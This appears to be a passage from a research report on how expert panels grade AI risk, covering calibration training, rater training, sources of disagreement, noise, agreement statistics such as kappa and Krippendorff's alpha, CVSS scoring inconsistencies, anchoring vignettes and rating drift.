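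The course also teaches people to check an estimate by comparing it with a bet. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a cyberattack at 3%. They imagine choosing between $1,000 if the attack happens and $1,000 if they draw a red ball from an urn in which 3 of the 100 balls are red. If they would rather draw from the urn, they think the attack is less likely than 3%, and they lower the estimate until they have no preference. Trainees then assume their answer is wrong, think of reasons why it might be, and revise it. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tried a similar exercise in which people listed reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one.

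### Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each session. The trainees improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result. About a third of the participants were already using probabilities well on some tasks before training. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Koriat and colleagues suggest that the trainees had learned simple adjustments to the size of the probabilities they reported, which would explain why the learning was so quick and transferred so poorly.

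Three to twelve months later, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested some of the trainees again, along with untrained people and eight people who worked on calibration research, including themselves. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980) reports the results for 500 questions, such as which of two cities has more people.

| Group | People | Correct answers | Average confidence minus share correct | Typical gap between confidence and results |
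|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12 | 68.4% | +5.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Trained | 15 | 66.7% | −2.9 points | 7.4 points |
| Calibration researchers | 8 | 75.0% | −6.8 points | 10.0 points |

The last column is the square root of the average squared gap. The trained group did best on this measure. All eight researchers were underconfident, because they knew that people are usually overconfident and overcorrected for it. They were about as badly calibrated as people who had never heard of this tendency.

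Even the trained group's advantage may have been partly luck. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so at some difficulty in between, the two errors cancel out. For the trained group, that was the difficulty at which they would get about 63% of answers right. They scored close to that on this test, at 67%, the same as at the end of their training. A much easier or harder test might have made them look no better than the others.

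None of the groups adjusted their confidence enough for difficulty. For every 10-point rise in accuracy from the hard questions to the easy ones, confidence rose by about 4 points in the untrained group, 3 in the trained group and 6 among the researchers. On a panel whose questions range from "can the model break into this browser?" to "will criminals use it against a power grid?", an expert who has learned to lower their confidence by 10 points on every answer will correct some answers too much and others too little.

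### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence that training improves real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, in which volunteers gave probabilities for 199 political and economic events. The team randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module of about 45 minutes.

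The module taught forecasters to start from a base rate, to average estimates from sources such as polls and statistical models, and to watch for common errors such as overconfidence. It included practice questions with answers. Both trained and untrained forecasters could see their accuracy scores during the tournament, so the experiment measured what the module added to this feedback.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for all four years. The scores are Brier scores, which range from 0 (perfect) to 2. The last column gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations, adjusted for question difficulty.

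| Year | Untrained: people, score | Trained: people, score | Improvement | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152, 0.42 | 119, 0.38 | 10% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 194, 0.39 | 205, 0.34 | 12% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 116, 0.34 | 97, 0.32 | 6% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 131, 0.38 | 102, 0.35 | 7% | 0.28 |

In the first year, a separate module on imagining different scenarios improved scores by 11%. These are good results for less than an hour of training, but the change in a typical forecast is small. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who puts 56% on the correct answer scores 0.39, and one who puts 59% on it scores 0.34.

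The comparison isn't a pure experiment, because it includes only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, and returning forecasters stayed in the same group. If the training encouraged the better forecasters to come back, it would look more effective than it was. Among newcomers alone, the improvements were 10%, 3% and 7% in the last three years, and none was large enough to rule out chance. But the difference favored training every time, so the training probably did help.

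Mellers and colleagues found that the training improved both calibration and discrimination, though the statistical evidence was stronger for discrimination. Base rates may explain this, since they help forecasters see which events are likely. In the fourth year, trained forecasters recorded which of the module's principles they had used, and those who cited a comparison with similar cases had the most accurate forecasts. The comparisons may not have caused the accuracy, however, because forecasters chose when to use them, and similar cases may be easiest to find for predictable events.

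Taking part in an earlier year did not by itself make forecasters significantly more accurate, so an institution shouldn't assume that its experts are learning just because they have served on several panels. But Chang and colleagues found that people who updated their forecasts more often had better scores.

### Better calibration or less confidence?

Kelly and Mandel gave the commercial course to 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. Before and after it, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions and gave 20 ranges, all about the populations of cities. Their 90% ranges were much too narrow at first. The course improved their calibration on the ranges by 1.05 standard deviations, a large effect that would make the course look successful if ranges were the only test.

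On the true-or-false questions, however, the analysts were already underconfident before the course, and they became more so afterwards, by 0.37 standard deviations. Those who improved most on one type of question did not tend to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the analysts had become less confident in general, not better at judging how much they knew. The course encourages lower confidence because its examples and exercises deal mainly with overconfidence. There was no control group, so some of the change may have come from taking the test twice, but this would not easily explain why overconfidence shrank while underconfidence grew.

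For rare harms, less confidence usually means a higher grade, because an expert who becomes less sure that a harm won't happen moves their probability up towards 50%. Suppose an expert's training moves the logarithm of their odds a fifth of the way to zero. An answer of 70% falls only to 66%, but an answer of 0.8% rises to 2.1%, which changes the grade on the invented scale from 2 to 3. This is an improvement if the expert had been overconfident about the system's safety. Otherwise, the training has raised the grade without any new evidence. Organisers should therefore test experts before training them, and tell each one about their own errors instead of warning everyone about overconfidence.

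### Training people to use the scale

John Bernardin and Ronald Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 for people who rate employees. A typical session lasts about 45 minutes. A trainer explains each quality on the rating form and describes behaviour that deserves a high, middling or low rating. The trainees then watch a video of a manager at work and rate the manager. The trainer writes their ratings on a board, the group discusses them, and the trainer explains which rating experienced assessors gave and why.

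A training session for AI risk could use short case files. Suppose one describes a fictional system that would cause $50 billion in losses, which falls in the gap between "severe" and "catastrophic" on the MIT severity scale. Half the trainees choose each level. The trainer announces that the panel will count such losses as "severe", then uses the next file to test whether everyone remembers. Two experts who expect the same loss will now give it the same grade, though they haven't learned anything about AI.

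The meta-analysis *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of more than four times as many studies as an earlier one from 1994. It confirmed that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* examined how the training works and found that trained raters' ideas of good and bad performance were closer to a reference standard than a control group's. Raters whose ideas were closer to the standard also rated more accurately.

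The size of the benefit depends on the measure of accuracy. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest improvements on Borman's differential accuracy, the correlation between a rater's scores and the target scores. A correlation ignores the overall level, so if three systems should get grades 1, 2 and 3, a rater who gives them 3, 4 and 5 has a perfect correlation even though every grade is two levels too high. Better results on this measure therefore show that trained raters rank people more accurately, but not that they have stopped being too strict or too lenient.

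The target scores also come from other raters. That is reasonable for a manager's performance on video, which experienced assessors can watch and discuss at length. But if a trainer's target grade for a real AI system is wrong, the training will teach the whole panel the same mistake, and their agreement will make it look more credible. Practising on files that state the probability or size of the harm is safer, because the scale's definition then determines the right grade.

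### Why a panel may need both

Suppose an AI system has a 3% chance of causing the harm, which is grade 3 on the invented scale, where grade 4 starts at 5%. Three experts grade it:

| Expert | Estimated probability | Where the expert thinks grade 4 starts | Grade | After scale training only | After probability training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 5% | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3% | 2% | 4 | 3 | 4 |
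| C | 8% | 10% | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Experts A and B give the same wrong grade for different reasons, so they need different training. Expert C's two errors cancel out, so training C only to use the scale would make the grade worse. The table assumes that each kind of training works perfectly, which neither does, but it shows why organisers shouldn't judge training only by whether the grades look more sensible afterwards. They should record the probability as well as the grade, to see which has changed.

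If a panel grades likelihood in numerical bands, it can ask experts only for probabilities and have the organisers convert them into grades, which removes most of the need for training on the scale. This doesn't work for letter grades on the quality of a company's safety framework, because a "C" doesn't correspond to a number. Those raters need scored examples more than practice with probabilities.

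### Does the skill carry over to AI risk?

Trivia-based training can help a panel only if the skill carries over to the experts' own field. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results are discouraging on this point, and in Kelly and Mandel's study the improvement did not carry over even between two kinds of question about city populations. The Good Judgment Project avoided much of this problem by training people for the kind of forecast they would make. A course for an AI panel could likewise use questions about software flaws, model releases and test results.

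Training also gives experts little practice with probabilities near zero. Most practice questions have answers between 50% and 100%, so trainees get little feedback on the difference between 0.1% and 1%. The closest evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up, where untrained people were wrong on 15% of the answers they gave with 100% confidence and trained people on 4%. This is a big improvement, but if experts are wrong 4% of the time when they are certain that a system is safe, the systems they put in grade 1 for that reason belong in grade 3.

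Training people to estimate low probabilities requires a lot of questions. If a trainee says "1%" for each of 200 independent events and the real rate is 3%, there is a 72% chance that five or more will happen, compared with 5% if the real rate is 1%. With 50 events, there is a 22% chance that none will happen, and the trainee would get no sign of a problem. Cybersecurity could provide enough practice, because companies disclose thousands of software flaws a year and attackers exploit only a small share of them.

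Linked events make the feedback harder to interpret. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that people who don't learn the outcomes as they go should expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose several AI systems share a safeguard, and an expert thinks 2% of them will cause harm if it works and 20% if it fails. If the expert considers both equally likely, they should estimate an 11% risk for each system, but the actual rate will be either 2% or 20%. A trainer who then told the expert to lower or raise all their estimates would be mistaking uncertainty about the safeguard for bias. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggest that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

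The time horizon also matters. The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days and a maximum of 418, while the MIT panel's forecasts cover five years, about 18 times that average. Even over the shorter period, forecasts made earlier were less accurate. Answers of 100% were right only about 70% of the time when given early, compared with about 90% when given near a question's close. Training generally helped at both stages, but nobody knows whether it would help with five-year forecasts.

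One question from the project is closer than most to forecasting a rare harm. In September 2011, forecasters estimated the chance of a deadly clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the base rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, but one surprising outcome doesn't prove that the training made forecasts worse.

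The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides the most direct evidence about AI. Its superforecasters and specialists have so far been about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more. This suggests that skill with probabilities doesn't carry over easily, since otherwise the superforecasters should have been more accurate than the specialists. They may have been misled by relying on base rates from a period when progress was slower, although using base rates improves most political forecasts.

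Forecasters can underestimate what AI models will be able to do and still overestimate how often the models will cause disasters, so underestimating capabilities is not enough reason for panels to raise their risk grades. Specialists in AI risk and superforecasters may also err in opposite directions, in which case training that moved both groups' estimates the same way would improve one group's and worsen the other's.

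### Existing courses and the missing trial

Organisations that assess risk already train people in elicitation. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation (EKE)* (Sahlin, Álvarez Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) describes 12 courses for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), with 149 participants. The courses covered how to manage an elicitation, prepare the evidence, run the Sheffield, Delphi and Cooke protocols, and report the results. Participants rated them 4.2 out of 5 on average in a feedback questionnaire, but such a questionnaire can't show whether anyone's judgements became more accurate. Sahlin and colleagues recommend adding a course for the experts themselves and another on questions answered with categories. The second would be the most relevant to risk grades.

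There appears to be no published study that has trained people who rate AI risk and measured the effect on their grades. A trial could randomly assign experts to four groups, which would receive probability training, scale training, both, or a general lecture of the same length. All of them would complete three tasks before and after the training:

- Grade fictional case files that state the probability of harm, to test whether they use the scale correctly.
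- Forecast several hundred AI and cybersecurity events that will resolve within a year, many with probabilities below 5%, to test calibration and discrimination.
- Grade a few real AI systems and give the probability behind each grade, to see how much the training changes the results that institutions would publish.

The forecasts should include both easy and hard questions, so that a general loss of confidence isn't mistaken for better calibration. If the effect were as small as in the last two years of the Good Judgment Project, about 0.3 standard deviations, the trial would need roughly 350 experts for an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than the 272 who took part in the MIT survey. For an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, about 126 would be enough. More experts can't make up for too few questions, because 350 people forecasting the same 20 events still provide only 20 outcomes.

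## Why do experts give the same system different grades?

Training can improve experts' probability estimates and their use of the scale, but experts disagree for other reasons too. They may have seen different evidence, drawn different conclusions from it or understood the question differently. Some would change their grade if they rated the same system again a month later.

The grades alone don't show which reason applies. Suppose experts A and B both believe an AI system has a 4% chance of causing the defined harm within a year. A applies the invented five-grade scale correctly and reports grade 3. B misremembers the start of grade 4 as 3% instead of 5% and reports grade 4, so they seem to disagree when they don't. Experts C and D both report grade 3 and seem to agree, but C believes the probability is 1.1% and D believes it is 4.9%.

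| Source of disagreement | Example | How organisers can look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Only one expert has read a test of the safeguards | Ask what each expert relied on, share it and ask again |
| Beliefs about the risk | Both have read the test, but only one thinks criminals would use the system | Ask for the probability of each step towards the harm |
| Cut-points | Both believe 4%, but they report different grades | Ask for the probability as well as the grade |
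| Reading of the item | One expert grades the model alone, the other grades it with its filters | Ask experts to describe what they graded |
| Values | Both believe 4%, but one reports a higher grade to be on the safe side | Ask about the risk and the right response separately |
| Inconsistency | An expert changes their grade without new evidence | Have the same person rate the system twice |

Organisers should try to remove disagreement that comes from cut-points, misreadings and inconsistency, because it reveals nothing about the system. Differences in belief are worth reporting because they show the regulator how uncertain the risk is. If experts differ in their values, the regulator should decide how cautious to be.

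### Agreement in discussion but not in ratings

Baret, Révai and colleagues describe an OECD project that asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from tests designed for people. In 2021, the experts gave conflicting ratings on the numeracy questions, but their written reasons and a group discussion showed that they largely agreed about what AI could do. Some had considered only whether a system could answer those particular questions, while others had treated the questions as samples of a broader ability.

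The experts also knew of different evidence. A specialist in language models may not have heard about recent progress in computer vision and so may underrate AI on questions with pictures. In the meeting, experts exchanged references and often said how they would change their ratings, but they didn't go back to the survey and change them. The recorded ratings therefore overstated the disagreement that remained after the meeting, though pressure to conform in the meeting may have hidden some of it.

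The project later gave experts a document with example questions and scoring rules, which reduced the misunderstandings. But the experts' ratings never agreed well enough, and the project began to look at benchmark results instead. Benchmarks are less useful for grading risk, because none measures how often criminals will misuse a system.

Some disagreement comes from experts' values, and no document can remove it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT survey, says its experts disagreed about who is vulnerable to AI risks largely because of facts, and about who is responsible largely because of values. For example, more data would not settle whether a company that rents out computing power is responsible for harm caused by its customers' AI systems. On severity, the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

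### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that should be the same. They divide it into three parts:

- Level noise is variation in the raters' average judgements, such as one judge's tendency to give longer sentences than another.
- Stable pattern noise is variation in how raters respond to particular cases. A judge who is lenient overall may be harsh towards fraudsters.
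- Occasion noise is variation in the same person's judgements of the same case at different times, for instance because of mood or the case they saw just before.

If the parts are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

total noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Suppose three raters give three AI systems a danger score from 0 to 100, and score them again a month later without new evidence:

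| | System X | System Y | System Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 22, 28 | 38, 32 | 57, 63 | 40 |
| Rater 2 | 28, 22 | 47, 53 | 78, 72 | 50 |
| Rater 3 | 37, 43 | 68, 62 | 72, 78 | 60 |

The raters' averages differ, at 40, 50 and 60, which is level noise. Rater 1 scores 10 points below the panel's average overall, but 15 points below on system Y and only 5 below on system X, which is pattern noise. Each rater's two scores for a system also differ by 6 points, which is occasion noise. An analysis of variance, which allows for the part of each difference due to chance, estimates the variances of level, pattern and occasion noise at 87.5, 28.5 and 18. Level noise is therefore about two-thirds of the total, so this panel would benefit most from an adjustment for strictness, such as the latent-variable model described earlier.

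Estimating all three parts requires several raters to score the same systems, and to score at least some of them twice. If the panel scored only system Y, nobody could tell whether rater 3 is strict in general or worried about that system in particular. If the raters scored every system only once, the analyst could estimate level noise but couldn't separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise. The best-known example in *Noise* has this problem, because its 208 US federal judges sentenced each of 16 hypothetical defendants only once. The average sentence was 7 years, and the standard deviations were 2.4 years for level noise and 2.4 years for stable pattern noise and occasion noise combined.

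When experts grade a system a second time, organisers must keep everything except the time the same. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the people who rate AI models' answers, defines a rater's consistency over time as giving the same response to the same item with the same wording, and measures the effects of wording and order separately. If organisers reworded the question for the second round, they couldn't tell whether an expert had changed their mind or reacted to the new words. Experts who remember their first answer may repeat it, so it also helps to leave a long gap and mix the repeated systems with new ones.

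Raters can agree on a ranking even when they assign different values. *(De)Noise* (2024) therefore measured both kinds of agreement in an experiment on estimating apartment prices. Three of the five interventions it tested made people more consistent in both their prices and their overall ranking, but a different intervention helped most with each.

Raters also differ in where they put each cut-point. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) analyses ratings of smells and finds that some raters differ clearly on the second cut-point of a scale for how "warm" a smell is. Some raters' use of the scale also shifted a lot depending on the smells they had already rated. A risk scale that offers only words has the same weakness, though people may find it easier to agree on risk bands than on "warm" smells.

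### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of systems to which two raters give the same grade. But raters who give nearly everything a "low" will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) gives the formula as

κ = (Pₒ − P꜀) / (1 − P꜀)

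where Pₒ is the observed agreement and P꜀ is the agreement expected by chance, if each rater used the grades as often as they actually did but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

This version treats a disagreement between grades 1 and 2 as being as bad as one between grades 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

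κ_w = 1 − (sum of dᵢⱼ × oᵢⱼ) / (sum of dᵢⱼ × eᵢⱼ)

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of systems to which one rater gives grade i and the other grade j, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The penalty dᵢⱼ is how many grades apart the two ratings are for linear weights, or the square of that number for quadratic weights.

The same ratings can show more or less agreement depending on how kappa weights disagreements of different sizes. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. Kappa was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights, which penalise small disagreements less relative to large ones. Many disagreements were about controls that a project's documents described but the assessors couldn't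 inspect directly, such as a promised vulnerability scan. A rule for such cases would probably improve agreement more than further practice.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to whole panels. According to Krippendorff (2021), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which suits panels whose members grade only the systems they know. The formula is

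α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For ordinal data, the distance between two grades is the number of ratings in between, plus half the ratings in each of the two grades. The disagreement is the square of this distance.

This avoids assuming that the grades are equally spaced, but it can hide disagreement about rare, high grades. Suppose a panel's 200 ratings include 100 in grade 1, 60 in grade 2, 30 in grade 3, 8 in grade 4 and 2 in grade 5. The distance between two neighbouring grades is half their combined ratings, which is 80 for grades 1 and 2 but only 5 for grades 4 and 5. These distances are then squared, so a disagreement between the two lowest grades counts 256 times as much as one between the two highest. Organisers who care most about the top of the scale should therefore choose their own distances, which the software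 package *krippendorffsalpha* allows.

### When almost every system is "low"

Suppose two raters grade 100 systems. They agree that 90 are "low", and each rates a different five of the remaining ten "high".

| | Rater 2: low | Rater 2: high |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: low | 90 | 5 |
| Rater 1: high | 5 | 0 |

The observed agreement is 90%. Each rater uses "low" for 95% of the systems, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, and kappa is

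(0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

Krippendorff's alpha is also about −0.05. If the raters had instead agreed on 45 "low" systems and 45 "high" ones and disagreed on the other ten, observed agreement would still have been 90%, but kappa would have been 0.8.

Weighted kappa can be low in real ratings even when the raters mostly agree. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates summaries of court rulings, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 on one criterion, although the raters gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

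Statisticians disagree about whether such results show a flaw in kappa. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Kilem Gwet objects that kappa's correction for chance treats all the ratings as if the raters had assigned them at random. Helena Kraemer and her colleagues reply that any measure will have low reliability when nearly all the cases are alike.

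The low kappa is a useful warning for risk grades, because a regulator mainly needs the panel to identify the dangerous systems, and these raters never agreed on one. But kappa is very unstable with so few "high" grades. If the raters had agreed on just one of the five systems each graded "high", it would have risen from −0.05 to 0.16. Organisers should publish the full table, or at least report agreement separately for each grade. Here, agreement is 95% for "low" (180 of the 190 "low" ratings matched the other rater's) and 0% for "high".

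A poor agreement score also doesn't show why raters disagree. In *Exposía* (2026), a study of how people assess student writing, alpha was slightly below zero on one criterion, probably because one group of raters gave scores about 0.3 points lower on average and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. If raters disagree mainly because some are stricter, adjusting for strictness may correct much of the disagreement.

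### Consensus at the ends of the scale

The experts in the MIT survey agreed much more often about extreme vulnerability than about moderate vulnerability. For each risk, they rated how vulnerable seven groups of people and organisations are, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they reached consensus on 81% of the pairings of a risk and a group with a median rating of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3.

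The ends of the scale may explain part of this. An expert who thinks someone is more than "extremely" vulnerable must still answer 5, whereas answers around 3 can spread in both directions.

Suppose opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one level, and each expert chooses the nearest level. If the curve is centred on 5, 69% of experts choose 5 and 93% choose 4 or 5. That meets the consensus rule described earlier, which requires over 60% of ratings on the median and at least 90% within one point of it. If the curve is centred on 3, only 38% choose 3 and 87% choose 2, 3 or 4, so the panel doesn't reach consensus even though opinions are equally spread. In this model, a panel can reach consensus at 5 with about twice the spread of opinion that it could have at 3. A panel split between very high and very low ratings may also have a median near the middle, which adds to the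 disagreement among systems with middling medians.

The experts may well find the extreme cases clearer, so the model doesn't show that the difference is only an artefact. Researchers could test whether it is by fitting a model of the underlying opinions to the public data, or by asking a new panel to use a scale with more levels at the top.

### Inconsistent scores for software flaws

Some of the best evidence on inconsistent grading comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security specialists use to grade the severity of software flaws. A rater answers eight questions, such as how an attacker would reach the system and whether the attack needs a user's help. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which determines a grade from "none" to "critical".

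In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate four flaws each. One was a common type of flaw that lets an attacker plant malicious code on a website, where it runs when someone opens the page. Only 58% said the attack needs a user's help, which is the correct answer according to the official examples. For a typical flaw of this type, answering that it doesn't raises the score from 6.1 ("medium") to 7.2 ("high").

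The participants found it even harder to judge whether an attack affects anything beyond the vulnerable component, and they split roughly 60 to 40 on every flaw the researchers checked. One wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Years of experience with CVSS didn't affect how often participants answered correctly, but those who used the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% had never consulted them. Another participant chose an answer arbitrarily to force the score down to "low", so people can still decide on the grade first when they use a detailed scale.

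Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their flaws again, mixed with two new ones:

| Flaw | People | Same grade | Lower grade | Higher grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code planted on a website | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its software version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protection against malicious code | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |

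Of the 118 grades, 51 (43%) changed, and 68% of the participants changed at least one. Grades went down 24 times and up 27 times, so the changes look like occasion noise rather than a systematic change over time. These figures probably overstate the inconsistency for ordinary flaws, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult ones. Two of the four flaws are weaknesses that an attacker can't exploit directly, and some participants doubted that CVSS should cover them. A small change in a score near a cut-point can also change the grade. Still, a panel that asks each expert only once can't detect this kind of noise.

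Organisations disagree as well. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared scores in the US National Vulnerability Database with those from software companies and other organisations that publish flaws. For flaws that both scored, 73% of the 266 organisations typically differed from the database on at least one of the eight answers.

Some organisations gave different scores to flaws they had described in identical words. Microsoft had 291 groups of such flaws, and the scores differed within 207 of them (71%). Flaws with the same description may still be different, though. When Zhang and colleagues also required the type of weakness and the affected product to match, the scores differed within 75 of 159 groups (47%).

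When asked, the database's staff and other specialists gave several reasons for the disagreement. Some of it was legitimate, since a flaw can be less dangerous in a product that has extra protection switched on by default. In other cases, the company knew details that it hadn't published, and the database's analysts assumed the worst where information was missing. Some flaws could be attacked in several ways, and organisations differed on which to score. The specialists also mentioned mistakes and ambiguous definitions.

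Better descriptions may have reduced the disagreement. If we assume the database agrees wherever it gives no score, the share of organisations that typically differed from it fell from 48% before February 2025 to 16% afterwards. Over the same period, the share of descriptions with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4%. Other changes could have contributed, but the result supports giving every expert a full evidence file.

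### Anchoring vignettes

If experts differ only in their cut-points, organisers can correct for this by asking them to grade the same fictional cases. Gary King and three colleagues developed this method, called anchoring vignettes, in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in their government, and the Chinese respondents reported having more. The respondents also rated short stories about people with different amounts of political influence. When the researchers compared each respondent's answer with that respondent's ratings of the stories, the Mexicans had more say by this measure.

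Suppose experts A, B, C and D from the start of this section use a five-grade scale without probability bands. They grade the real system and three fictional ones, whose chances of causing the harm are 1%, 3% and 10%.

| Expert | Belief about the real system | Its grade | Grades for the 1%, 3% and 10% vignettes | Position of the real system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 3 | 1, 2, 4 | Between 3% and 10% |
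| B | 4% | 4 | 2, 3, 5 | Between 3% and 10% |
| C | 1.1% | 3 | 3, 4, 5 | Level with 1% |
| D | 4.9% | 3 | 2, 2, 4 | Between 3% and 10% |

The last column uses only the grades, but it shows that A and B agree and that C is less worried than D. King and his colleagues also proposed a statistical version, which estimates each person's cut-points from the vignettes.

The method relies on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that raters apply the same cut-points to the vignettes as to the real case. An expert might violate this assumption by grading a famous company's model more cautiously than a fictional one, knowing that the grade will make headlines. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone sees the same level of risk in each vignette, apart from random error. Teresa Bago d'Uva and her colleagues tested both assumptions in *Slipping Anchor?* (2011), using older English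 people's ratings of their own health, and rejected both for physical functioning.

Vignette equivalence is especially doubtful for AI. A vignette might describe a model that can find unknown software flaws but has strong filters. An expert who expects criminals to get past the filters will give it a high grade, and so will an expert with low cut-points. The correction would treat both as strict and could remove a real disagreement about the danger. Organisers can avoid this problem by stating the probability in the vignette, but if they are willing to use probabilities, they can also ask experts for them about the real system.

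Vignettes are therefore more useful for scales that don't measure probability, such as letter grades for companies' safety frameworks. Raters could grade a few short fictional frameworks along with the real ones, which would show whether a C from one rater means the same as a B from another. Raters might still disagree about how much an outside audit matters, so the organisers should also ask for their reasons.

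## Why do grades drift when a scale is used repeatedly?

Rating drift is a consistent shift, up or down, in the grade that raters give the same level of risk. When people graded the same software flaws nine months apart, about as many grades went down as up, which suggests noise rather than drift. Drift is hard to spot because grades rise both when a panel becomes stricter and when the systems it grades become more dangerous.

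Small changes in raters' strictness add up over time. In the latent-variable model described earlier, an average rater had a 27% chance of giving one system a grade of 4 or 5. If the whole panel's strictness rises by half a unit a year, that chance rises to 38% after one year and 50% after two, even though the system has not become more dangerous.

### What can move a grade besides the risk

- **Reworded anchors.** If MIT extended "severe" to losses of $100 billion, a $50 billion loss that some experts had called catastrophic would become severe.
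- **New indicators.** A report card that adds a question about military work can lower a company's grade for contracts it signed years ago.
- **A changed panel.** A strict expert may replace a lenient one.
- **Changed raters.** The same people may become stricter or more lenient with experience, or because they compare each system with the others they have graded.
- **More disclosure.** A developer that starts to publish its safety tests may earn a better grade for its practices without changing them. Its risk grade may get worse, because the tests reveal problems that were there all along.
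- **Incentives.** A developer that grades its own model has a reason to avoid any grade that would delay the release. Companies also learn which steps earn points from outside graders.
- **A full top grade.** Once a model has the highest grade, a more dangerous successor can only get the same one. OpenAI graded both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity, which doesn't show whether either is more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra.

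When many systems already have the top grade, changes in their risk can be hidden, whereas the other causes of drift can make risk appear to change when it hasn't. Raters may also respond to a crowded top grade by reserving it for the very worst systems, so that a model they would once have graded "critical" is now graded "high".

### When the dangerous cases become rarer

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people widen a category when its members become rare. In the first of seven experiments, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range gradually fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they would probably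 have rejected at the start. Students whose mix of dots stayed the same barely changed their answers.

The effect persisted even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would "definitely decrease", told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. It appeared whether the decrease was sudden or gradual. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed, and participants became less willing to call a dot blue.

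Two further experiments used more complex judgements. In one, participants saw 800 computer-generated faces and decided whether each person was a threat. As threatening faces became rarer, they began to see neutral faces as threatening. In the other, participants acted as members of a research ethics board and accepted or rejected 240 proposals. Unethical proposals became rarer after the first 96, and participants then rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

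The ethics experiment is the closest to risk grading, but its participants gave yes-or-no answers to hundreds of short items in a row, without probability bands or reference cases. An expert panel may grade a dozen AI systems a year, with a long evidence file for each. The experiments therefore show that people's cut-points can move without their noticing, but not how far an expert's would move from one year to the next.

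The reversed effect is more relevant if AI systems are becoming more dangerous. Like the comparisons within a batch described earlier, it would make a very risky model seem ordinary, so the panel's grades would understate the rise in risk. If safeguards instead removed most of the obvious dangers, the panel might start grading minor problems as "high", and the public would not learn that the safeguards had worked.

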